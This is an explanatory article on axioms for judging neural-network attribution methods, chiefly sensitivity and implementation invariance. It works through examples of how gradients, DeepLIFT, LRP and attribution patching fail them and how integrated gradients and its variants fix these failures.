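# Sensitivity and implementation invariance: axioms for judging attribution methods, and how discrete-gradient methods break them

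## What is an attribution, and why are attribution methods judged by axioms?

An attribution method takes a single prediction of a trained neural network and divides it among the features of the input. For a network that labels photographs, the features are pixels, and the result is usually a heatmap whose brightest pixels contributed most to the label. People use these maps to check what a network relies on. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied one method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and most of the credit fell on a few spots that looked like lesions. On a chemistry network, they noticed that several atoms in one molecule received identical credit although they had different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture. More recently, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied the same method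 to graph-based models of the Earth system, including a case on Hurricane Laura.

Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey's survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites measurements by Krishna and colleagues across six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because there is no known correct answer to compare the explanations with, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed judging the methods by axioms, which are conditions that a method must meet for every network. They called two of them fundamental. Sensitivity requires that a feature receive some credit if changing it alone changes the prediction. Implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function receive the same attributions. They said most existing methods broke one or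 the other, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which both pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer.

### The network as a function

A trained network is a function F that takes n numbers x₁, …, xₙ and returns a number. (A classifier returns one score per class, but an explanation concerns one score at a time.) The inputs pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

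A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the arithmetic:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), F = 3h₁ + h₂

At the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 both neurons output 3, so F = 12.

The gradient of F is the list of its partial derivatives ∂F/∂x₁, …, ∂F/∂xₙ. Each one measures how fast the output changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. A ReLU has slope 1 where z is positive and slope 0 where z is negative. To find a feature's derivative for the whole network, we use the chain rule, multiplying the slopes along each route from the feature to the output and adding the products. Here x₁ reaches F through h₁ with slope 2 × 3 and through h₂ with slope 1 × 1, so ∂F/∂x₁ = 7. For x₂ the routes give −1 × 3 and 1 × 1, so ∂F/∂x₂ = −2. Substituting the hidden neurons into F gives 7x₁ − 2x₂ near this input, which has the same two slopes. Backpropagation does the same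 calculation from the output backwards, which yields the derivatives for all features in one pass.

### Credit relative to a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define an attribution of the prediction at x, relative to a baseline input x′, as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). The definition includes a baseline because people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A pixel cannot be absent from an image, since the network's input must have a number in every position, so the baseline provides a value to stand in for absence.

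For image networks the usual stand-in is a black image, on which the class score is close to zero. For text, each word's numerical representation can be replaced with a vector of zeros, though no word corresponds to that vector. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents DeepLIFT, calls the stand-in a "reference" and recommends asking what one wants to measure differences against. Its reference for handwritten digits was all zeros, the background of the images. For DNA sequences it used either the background frequencies of the four bases or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

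The choice of baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey take F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves F at 0, and two standard methods give each feature a credit of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ differs from the input, so it gets all the credit. Both attributions are sound, but they explain the same prediction relative to different baselines.

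### The linear case

There is one kind of model on which hardly anyone disputes the right attribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, and the model predicts 115,000. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. To find how much of the 115,000 came from each investment, we multiply each coefficient by the amount invested. The first contributed 105,000 and the second 10,000, which reverses the order given by the gradient.

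The implicit baseline is an investor who puts in nothing. Compared with someone who had put 80,000 into the first and the same 1,000 into the second, the first investment accounts for 1.05 × 20,000 = 21,000 and the second for zero. In general, for a linear model with coefficients wᵢ,

aᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − xᵢ′)

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, call this division "natural". It is natural because the effect of one feature does not depend on the values of the others, so the order in which one switches them from baseline to input makes no difference. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare, including DeepLIFT and a version of LRP, give the same attributions on linear models.

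A deep network has no single coefficient per feature, but it has a gradient, and the obvious move is to put the derivative where the coefficient was. That is gradient × input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order Taylor approximation, a straight-line estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Its baseline is therefore all zeros; for any other baseline, one multiplies the gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′ instead of xᵢ. On the two-neuron network above, it gives 2 × 7 = 14 to x₁ and 1 × (−2) = −2 to x₂. The negative value means that x₂ lowered the score.

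### Completeness and its other names

In these examples the parts add up to the whole: 105,000 and 10,000 make 115,000, while 14 and −2 make 12. Completeness is the requirement that this always happen:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

A complete attribution is in the units of the score and accounts for all of it. This is most important when the score's numeric value matters, as in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's example of a model that sets insurance premiums.

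This condition has several names. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje call it summation-to-delta, where delta is the difference from the reference. In cooperative game theory, where the problem is to share a joint payoff among players, it is called efficiency. In work on SHAP, a family of methods derived from that theory, it is called local accuracy, and it means that the attributions plus the prediction at the baseline must equal F(x). LRP has a conservation rule, under which each layer passes on exactly as much credit as it receives. Because the credit that enters at the top is F(x), conservation amounts to completeness only if the prediction at the baseline is zero.

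Gradient × input is not complete in general. Sun and Sundararajan show this with a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount, the unit price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, a change of 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, or 130.5 in all. Using the derivatives at the initial values instead gives 1, 44 and 2, or 47 in all. Neither total equals 86 because the derivatives change between the initial and final values.

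A single ReLU can cause the same problem. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider one with a bias of −10, which outputs 0 up to x = 10 and x − 10 above that. Gradient × input attributes 0 to x at x = 9.9 but 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1.

Completeness alone does not determine how to divide the 86, since a rule that attributed all of it to the exchange rate would also be complete. We need another way to choose among the complete methods, and the natural candidate is an experiment.

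### Why experiments did not settle the matter

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan first tried experiments. Their 2016 preprint, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, and compared it with the plain gradient on an image classifier. One comparison was a deletion test, based on a design by Samek and colleagues, that measured how far the score fell as the pixels with the highest attributions were blacked out. On 150 images, they blacked out the top 5,000 pixels, a tenth of each image, in steps of 100. The score fell further when integrated gradients had picked the pixels. They also took 100 images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects, and measured how much of the attribution was inside the boxes. Integrated gradients put a larger share inside than the plain gradient did on 82 of these images,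 and the average difference was 8.4%.

These results are respectable, but the preprint gives reasons to distrust both. An image with scattered black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall simply because the input is strange. The boxes are unreliable because a network may also use context. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also gave credit to the leaf. If the network does use the leaf, that explanation is correct, but the box test counts it as an error. The remaining option was to look at many heatmaps, which the preprint concedes is subjective and open to cherry-picking. Ancona and colleagues add that people favour explanations that match their expectations, and may therefore penalise a method that accurately explains a network that works in an unexpected way.

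These objections stem from the difficulty of telling whether an odd attribution map reflects the network's behaviour or a fault in the attribution method. On a photograph of a reflex camera, the largest gradients fell mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Either the network was oddly relying on those regions or the map was wrong. The 2016 preprint tested this by blacking out the regions. The score rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, and the preprint concluded that the gradient was at fault. That is plausible, but it assumes that the network treats a partly black photograph as it treats a normal one. By 2017, the same researchers could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of tampering with the data from faults in the network or the attribution method.

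Later work on deletion tests supports them. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images, varying only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as zeros, noise or an average. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. Replacements that removed information well also tended to produce unnatural images.

They also prove that the ranking depends on the replacement even for linear models, as the investment example shows. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the first investment matters more. Adding random noise from the same range to either feature changes the output, on average, in proportion to wᵢ alone, so the second matters more. Gradient × input gets the best possible score when the replacement is zero, and the plain gradient gets it when the replacement is uniform noise. In 2017 Sundararajan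 and colleagues thought deletion was less of a concern for linear models, because removing a feature doesn't cause strange interactions. Linear models do avoid that problem, but the test still needs a definition of removal, and which method scores best depends on that definition.

In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions of an image pushed the model towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still in plain view. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several fixes, including ROAR, which retrains the model to separate a feature's importance from the strangeness of the altered input, and ROAD, which fills the gaps with estimated values instead. However, the retrained network is no longer the one whose prediction needed explaining. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness*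 (2025), the standard benchmarks are still deletion and its reverse, insertion, which adds the top-ranked pixels to an empty image. The paper also shows that a method can reach leading insertion scores by optimising the metric directly, through internal computations that the original image does not support. *GNN-VIEW* still uses deletion to check its maps.

An axiom avoids the identification problem because it concerns only the method. We can prove that a method satisfies completeness, or refute the claim with a single counterexample, even a three-neuron network worked through on paper. We don't need to alter any images, and it doesn't matter how well the network performs. But people have to find the axiom compelling. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge this, writing that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

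### The debt to cost-sharing

The 2016 preprint presents its requirements as properties, not yet as a system of axioms. The main ones are that attributions add up to the score and that they do not depend on how the network is implemented. The 2017 paper turns such properties into axioms and bases its case for integrated gradients on them.

This approach was modeled on cost-sharing theory in economics, which is about how to split the cost of a joint project among several parties when the total depends on what each of them demands. Economists set conditions, such as that a party whose demand never affects the cost pays nothing, and then work out which rules meet them. Completeness corresponds to a condition called budget balance, which requires the shares to add up to the total cost. Sun and Sundararajan had applied this approach to attribution in 2011. They let the variables move between any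 two sets of values instead of starting from zero. They also allowed negative shares, which make little sense when splitting a cost but are normal for a pixel that lowers a score.

Their functions were short formulas, known exactly and "not learned from data". Applying the approach to neural networks required a condition that economists had never needed to state. A cost function is just a mathematical function, so how someone computes it cannot affect the shares. A network also has a particular arrangement of neurons, and a method that works backward through them may give different answers for different arrangements that compute the same function.

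## What does the sensitivity axiom require, and why do plain gradients fail it?

Sensitivity concerns only the function that a network computes, so we can set the arrangement of its neurons aside for now. Sundararajan and colleagues state the axiom in two parts:

Sensitivity(a) requires that if an input x and a baseline x′ differ in exactly one feature, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then that feature's attribution is nonzero.

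Sensitivity(b): if F does not depend on a feature, then that feature's attribution is always zero.

Part (b), which economists who work on cost-sharing call the dummy axiom, does not follow from part (a) and completeness. Suppose a method divides the change in the prediction equally among all the features that changed. This method is complete and satisfies (a), but if F = x₁ and both x₁ and x₂ go from 0 to 1, it attributes half the change to x₂, which has no effect on F.

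Part (a) is a weak requirement. It doesn't fix the size or sign of the attribution, so a method could give −0.001 to a feature that raised the score from 0 to 1. It also doesn't apply when the input and baseline differ in two or more features. A photograph differs from a black image in almost every pixel, so for that pair (a) permits any attribution, including a map of zeros. This weakness makes the axiom hard to reject. People may disagree about how to divide credit among features that interact, but in the easiest case, where only one feature has changed, that feature accounts for the whole change in the score, so a method that gives it zero is wrong.

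Two other properties have confusingly similar names. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, requires the attributions of any n features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed together. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness. If n is 1, each feature's attribution must equal the effect of removing it alone, which occlusion (blanking out one feature at a time) satisfies by construction. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input moves slightly. Lower values are better, whereas a method either satisfies or breaks the sensitivity axiom.

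### A function that goes flat

Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients break (a) with a network of one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Below x = 1 the ReLU is active and f(x) = x. Above x = 1 the ReLU outputs zero and f stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature, so it must receive some credit. But the slope of f at x = 2 is zero, and multiplying it by the change in the input still gives 2 × 0 = 0.

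At x = 0.5 the same calculation gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly right. The method fails only once the input has passed the point where the function flattens. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, which correctly describes the effect of a small change in x. But an attribution has to account for the whole move from 0 to 2, and the output changes only before x reaches 1.

Gradients do satisfy (b), since the derivative with respect to an irrelevant feature is zero everywhere. A bad attribution can still satisfy (a). In the previous section, gradient × input gave far too much credit to the input of a ReLU with a bias of −10. That breaks completeness but not (a), because the attribution isn't zero.

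### Saturation in trained networks

One counterexample is enough to show that gradients fail the axiom, but trained networks might rarely operate in flat regions. In their 2016 preprint, Sundararajan and colleagues checked this on Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They multiplied the pixel intensities of thirty random images by a factor α, raised it from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and plotted the winning class's score against α. All thirty curves flattened as α increased, most of them by about α = 0.2.

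The softmax alone doesn't explain the flattening. It is the final step, which converts the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, so its output has to level off. But the curves also flattened for images whose final score was well below 1, and so did the scores before the softmax and the activity in layers inside the network. In the deepest layer examined, which has 50,176 neurons, the pattern of activity was nearly the same as for the full image once α exceeded 0.6.

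The curves have a direct connection to gradient × input. With a black baseline, the slope of the curve at α = 1 is

x₁ · ∂F/∂x₁ + … + xₙ · ∂F/∂xₙ

which is the total of the gradient × input attributions. If the curve is flat there, the attributions add up to almost nothing, even when the score they should account for is close to 1. This does not prove that each pixel's gradient is tiny, since large positive and negative terms could cancel. For the photograph of the reflex camera, though, the preprint also plotted the average size of the gradients, and it was nearly zero at high values of α. At low values the gradients were much larger and the strongest ones lay on the camera. The region above the camera gained importance only as α increased, when the score had little left to gain. That explains the misleading map in the previous section.

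Other networks saturated to different degrees. In a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, the flat region for 25 active molecules covered only the last tenth of the scale. For twenty passages, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the numerical representations of ten words in an LSTM, an older type of language model, and tracked the score of the next word. The score flattened around α = 1. In one example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, which would suggest the word hardly mattered and slightly hurt the prediction.

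This behavior is a little surprising in accurate networks, because saturated neurons are known to make training difficult. The preprint's hypothesis is that the gradients of important features vanish only after the network has learned those features well, when the input is far from the boundary between classes. The experiment didn't test this. It dimmed all the pixels at once, whereas (a) concerns a change to one feature, so the thirty curves don't count as violations of the axiom. They do show that the flatness behind the one-ReLU example is common in at least one large image network.

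### Features that backpropagation drops

A method can also break (a) without saturation. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation produce heatmaps by sending a signal backwards from the output, as ordinary backpropagation does, except that they discard negative signals at the ReLUs. The resulting maps show what supports a prediction, but a feature that only lowers the score can vanish from them.

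Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The output is 2 at the baseline (3, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1). Only x₂ has changed, so (a) requires it to receive credit. All the neurons are active at the input and the ordinary gradient for x₂ is −1, so there is no saturation. But x₂ enters the sum with a minus sign, so the signal arriving at ReLU(x₂) is negative. Both methods stop the signal there and give x₂ zero credit. They give x₂ zero at every other input for the same reason.

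Both methods fail on the one-ReLU function too. Its ReLU also has a minus sign in front, so they give x zero attribution even at x = 0.5, where the plain gradient works.

LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, doesn't use backpropagation. It samples inputs near the one to be explained, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, typically a linear one whose coefficients serve as the explanation. Since it uses only inputs and outputs, the arrangement of the neurons can't affect it. Whether it satisfies (a) depends on how far the samples spread. For the one-ReLU function at x = 2, samples between 1.5 and 2.5 all have the output 1, so the fitted line is flat and x gets zero. Samples below 1 would tilt the line, but the method doesn't ensure that any reach that far. Sundararajan and colleagues add that for an image with many thousands of pixels, exploring the neighbourhood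 and fitting the model take a lot of computation.

### Integrated gradients

If the trouble is that the gradient at the input misses what happened on the way there, we can measure the gradient along the way. Integrated gradients does this on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The point x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The integral averages the derivative along the line between them, and the factor in front is the change in the feature.

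For the one-ReLU function with baseline 0 and input 2, the point at α is 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole change in the output. In the example where guided backpropagation failed, the derivative for x₂ is −1 along the whole path from (3, 0) to (3, 1), so x₂ gets −1, which is also the whole change in the output.

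For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so we replace it with a sum. We compute the gradient at m evenly spaced points and average:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, the one-ReLU example uses the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the sum is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With m = 25, the sum is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Completeness provides a check, because if the attributions don't add up to approximately F(x) − F(x′), more steps are needed.

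On the sentence about the shareholders, integrated gradients gave "more" an attribution of 0.66, and the attributions of the four words summed to 0.532, against a predicted probability of 0.531. This is easier to interpret than −0.0009, although the people who proposed the method chose the example.

A drawback of integrated gradients is that the attribution depends on how the network treats the inputs between the baseline and the actual input, which may be unrealistic. A photograph at half brightness is plausible, but no molecule contains half an atom. Sundararajan and colleagues reply that the network's operations treat all inputs as real numbers. They also speculate that scaling an input up from the baseline activates the relevant ReLUs one after another, so the path passes through the events that produced the prediction.

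### From completeness to Sensitivity(a)

For integrated gradients, (a) follows from completeness and the formula for the attributions. Suppose x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′). For every other feature j, the factor xⱼ − xⱼ′ in the formula is zero, so aⱼ = 0. By completeness, aᵢ must then equal F(x) − F(x′), which is not zero, as (a) requires.

Sundararajan and colleagues state the result more briefly, as "Completeness implies Sensitivity(a)", and leave the necessary middle step implicit. The rule from the previous section that gives every change in spending to the exchange rate is complete, but if only the price has changed, the price gets zero and the rule breaks (a). The implication holds for methods that give nothing to unchanged features, because completeness then requires them to give the whole change in output to a feature that changes alone. The reverse implication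 fails, since doubling every integrated gradient would preserve (a) but break completeness.

Integrated gradients is complete because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α increases, F changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum over all features of the derivative times (xᵢ − xᵢ′). Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and each feature's term integrates to its integrated gradient. This holds for a ReLU network as long as the path crosses the network's kinks at isolated points. Integrated gradients also satisfies part (b), since an irrelevant feature has a derivative of zero at every point on the path.

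### Zero gradients inside language models

Researchers also use attribution on the internal components of language models, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP neurons, which process each position separately. The direct way to measure a component's effect is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version, for example with a name changed. They then copy the component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure the effect on the answer. Each component needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put the number of neurons to test at 2.7 billion for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

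Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and L is a measure of the model's answer, with the derivative taken on the clean prompt. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores the connections between components in the same way. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this is essentially gradient × input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. It therefore has the same weakness. If L is flat at the clean activation, a component gets a score near zero even if patching it would change the answer a lot.

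EAP fails completely when L is the KL divergence, a popular choice that measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patching, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP therefore gives every connection in the model a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues adopted the fix as well as the explanation of the problem. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the numerical representations of the words in the two prompts, runs the model on several such blends, and averages the gradient over these runs. They found that five steps were enough. The proof of completeness does not apply to EAP-IG, because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the change in an activation deeper in the network, and that activation may follow a curve even though the inputs move in a straight line.

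They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, a model with 32,491 connections. For each task they used the scores to pick a circuit, a small set of connections, then corrupted everything outside it and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In a test of whether the model matches a verb to its subject ("The keys on the cabinet … are"), EAP's circuits preserved none of the performance until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had missed the essential connection from the input to the first MLP layer, while EAP-IG gave it a high score. On matching capitals to countries, EAP-IG kept at least 0.2 more of the performance at every circuit size. On completing a range of years, the gap was about 0.1. On indirect object identification, where the model must work out that John gave the milk to Mary, both methods levelled off at 0.6, while circuits from real patching exceeded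 0.8.

EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP, but the evidence that it does so by repairing saturated gradients is indirect. Hanna and colleagues found that its errors in estimating the effects of patching were not consistently smaller than EAP's, although its scores correlated better with the true effects and it was better at identifying the top few dozen connections.

Kramár and colleagues traced saturation more precisely, to the softmax that sets how much weight an attention head gives each earlier position. When one position has nearly all the weight, small changes in the softmax's inputs have almost no effect. On Pythia-12B, many of the components that attribution patching had wrongly ranked as unimportant were inputs to such a softmax, and patching them changed the attention weights a great deal. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the patched value and uses the gradient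 only for the rest of the network, without any integration. This takes one full-sized step across the nonlinearity, as DeepLIFT does at every neuron.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation, a separate problem from saturation. A component can affect the answer both directly and through later layers, and if the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make the estimated total far too small. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Integrated gradients doesn't specifically fix this problem, because an estimate can be zero even when the function isn't flat.

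By 2026 saturation had become a routine reason for choosing EAP-IG. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites it in tracing why language models overstate their confidence in their answers. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) cites it in work on editing the facts a model has stored, and warns that plain gradients yield "broken" circuits with parts missing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describe the same failure. A variant, *EAP-GP* (2025), replaces the straight line with a path adjusted according to the gradients along it. The general approach also has some independent support. On the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to switch off were the best at locating circuits.

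*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of the error. Zhang and Wang compared estimates with the true effects of patching the five most important components in each task, and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their version of integrated gradients follows a straight line in the activation of one attention head at a time. They also tested their own correction, which adds a second-derivative term to the estimate and can proceed in several steps.

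| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | too expensive | 3.5% |

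Integrated gradients removed most of the error on the name task but little of it on factual recall. The factual recall result is odd because integrating along the patch should recover the true effect exactly if the steps are fine enough. The second-order correction left almost the same errors, which suggests that some of the remaining error would persist even with finer steps. Compute is also an obstacle, since treating each head separately would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on the 8-billion-parameter model. EAP-IG avoids this by scoring all connections from the same few runs.

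Zhang and Wang also dispute where the error comes from. They found that the curvature that mattered came from the response of the network downstream, and that it was almost unrelated to the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. They conclude that local repairs such as AtP\* are incomplete. However, they did not include AtP\* in the comparison, and they measured local curvature on MLP neurons, whereas AtP\* repairs attention.

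Adding a second derivative does not by itself solve the problem of flat regions. On the one-ReLU function at x = 2, the slope and the curvature are both zero, so a single corrected step back to the baseline still gives an estimated change of zero. The error bounds that Zhang and Wang prove don't apply here because they assume a smooth function, which excludes the ReLU. Five steps give −0.8, against a true change of −1. Integrated gradients came equally close with five steps. Both methods detect a change because some of their points lie below x = 1, where the function has a slope.

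## Why should two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions?

Sensitivity compares one network's predictions at two inputs, while implementation invariance compares two networks at the same input. Two networks are functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every possible input, however much their layers and weights differ. Implementation invariance requires that functionally equivalent networks receive identical attributions. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) puts it, an attribution may depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs.

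Two networks are equivalent only if they give the same output for every possible input, including images of pure static. Networks that agree only on realistic photographs are not equivalent, so their attributions can differ without violating the axiom.

Everything else that the method uses must stay the same when comparing the two networks. Changing the baseline can change the attributions without breaking the axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes this condition explicit for a variant whose path from baseline to input follows a graph of causes and effects. Both networks must use the same graph, since a different graph is meant to give different attributions. LIME must use the same random samples for both networks, because even two runs on a single network can give different attributions.

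Many methods satisfy the axiom automatically. SHAP and LIME do because they use only the network's inputs and outputs, as *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) points out. Gradients satisfy it because equal functions have equal gradients, and integrated gradients satisfies it because it averages gradients. Even a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) defines attribution methods as operating on functions, which makes invariance true by definition, but it acknowledges that a method could also depend on the implementation. DeepLIFT and LRP depend on the implementation because their rules use the weights and the order of operations as well as the function F.

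### A pair of equivalent networks

To show that DeepLIFT and LRP break the axiom, Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks. One is the function on which guided backpropagation failed in the previous section:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The only difference is that f subtracts 1 after the ReLU on x₁ and g subtracts it before. Let h be the sum inside the outer ReLU of f, and k the sum inside the outer ReLU of g:

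h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂), k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)

To prove that f and g are equivalent, we consider large and small values of x₁ separately.

If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so h = k and f = g.

If x₁ is below 1, then ReLU(x₁) is also below 1, so ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative. ReLU(x₂) is never negative, so subtracting it leaves h negative, and f = 0. In the other network, ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero, so k = −ReLU(x₂), which is zero or negative, and g = 0 as well.

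A few values show what happens inside:

| x₁ | x₂ | h | k | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The inner sums differ whenever x₁ is below 1, but the outer ReLU turns both into zero, so f and g always have the same output. At the input (3, 1) even the inner sums are equal, yet DeepLIFT and LRP each give f and g different attributions.

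### How equivalent networks arise

The pair may look contrived, but every trained network has many functionally equivalent versions, and engineers produce some of them routinely. The two-neuron network from the first section is a convenient example:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), F = 3h₁ + h₂

The simplest way to rewrite a network without changing its function is to swap two neurons in a layer, along with their weights. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the network computes the same function in all of them. Neither DeepLIFT nor LRP depends on the order, so their attributions stay the same.

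We can also move a positive factor from one side of a ReLU to the other, since ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any c above zero. Here we multiply the weights going into h₁ by 10 and divide the weight coming out of it by 10:

h₁ = ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂), F = 0.3h₁ + h₂

At the input (2, 1), h₁ now outputs 30 instead of 3, but it still adds 9 to F. So the size of a neuron's activation is a poor measure of the neuron's importance unless we also know its outgoing weights.

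Batch normalization is a common source of equivalent networks in practice. This is a layer that keeps the values inside a network in a stable range during training, by standardizing each one and then applying a learned scale and shift. After training all its numbers are fixed, and it computes

BN(z) = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. If the preceding layer computes z = wx + b, a single layer can do the work of both. Pahde and colleagues give the formulas, which also include a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Without it, they are

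new weight = γw/σ, new bias = γ(b − μ)/σ + β

Take w = 2, b = 1, μ = 5, σ = 4, γ = 8 and β = 3. The network first computes 2x + 1, then 2(2x + 1 − 5) + 3, which equals 4x − 5. The formulas give the same weight of 4 and bias of −5 directly. Engineers often merge layers this way to make a trained network run faster.

Adding neurons can also leave the function unchanged. We could replace h₂ with two identical copies, each with half of the outgoing weight. Or we could add two more copies of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with outgoing weights of +5 and −5, which always cancel. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a cancelling pair in an image classifier in which some regions of the input could not affect the score. With the pair in place, an LRP rule that credits only positive contributions gave most of the attribution to those regions.

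Max-pooling, an operation that passes on the largest of several values, has an equivalent form made of ReLUs:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

With a = 5 and b = 3, this is 3 + 2 = 5. A layer that contains only ReLUs can still pass b forward as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). At b = 0, this expression is a small exception to the invariance of gradients. A ReLU has no defined slope at zero, and software usually uses 0, so backpropagation gives the expression a slope of 0 there, although it equals b and has a slope of 1. This makes no difference to integrated gradients if the path crosses such points without staying on them.

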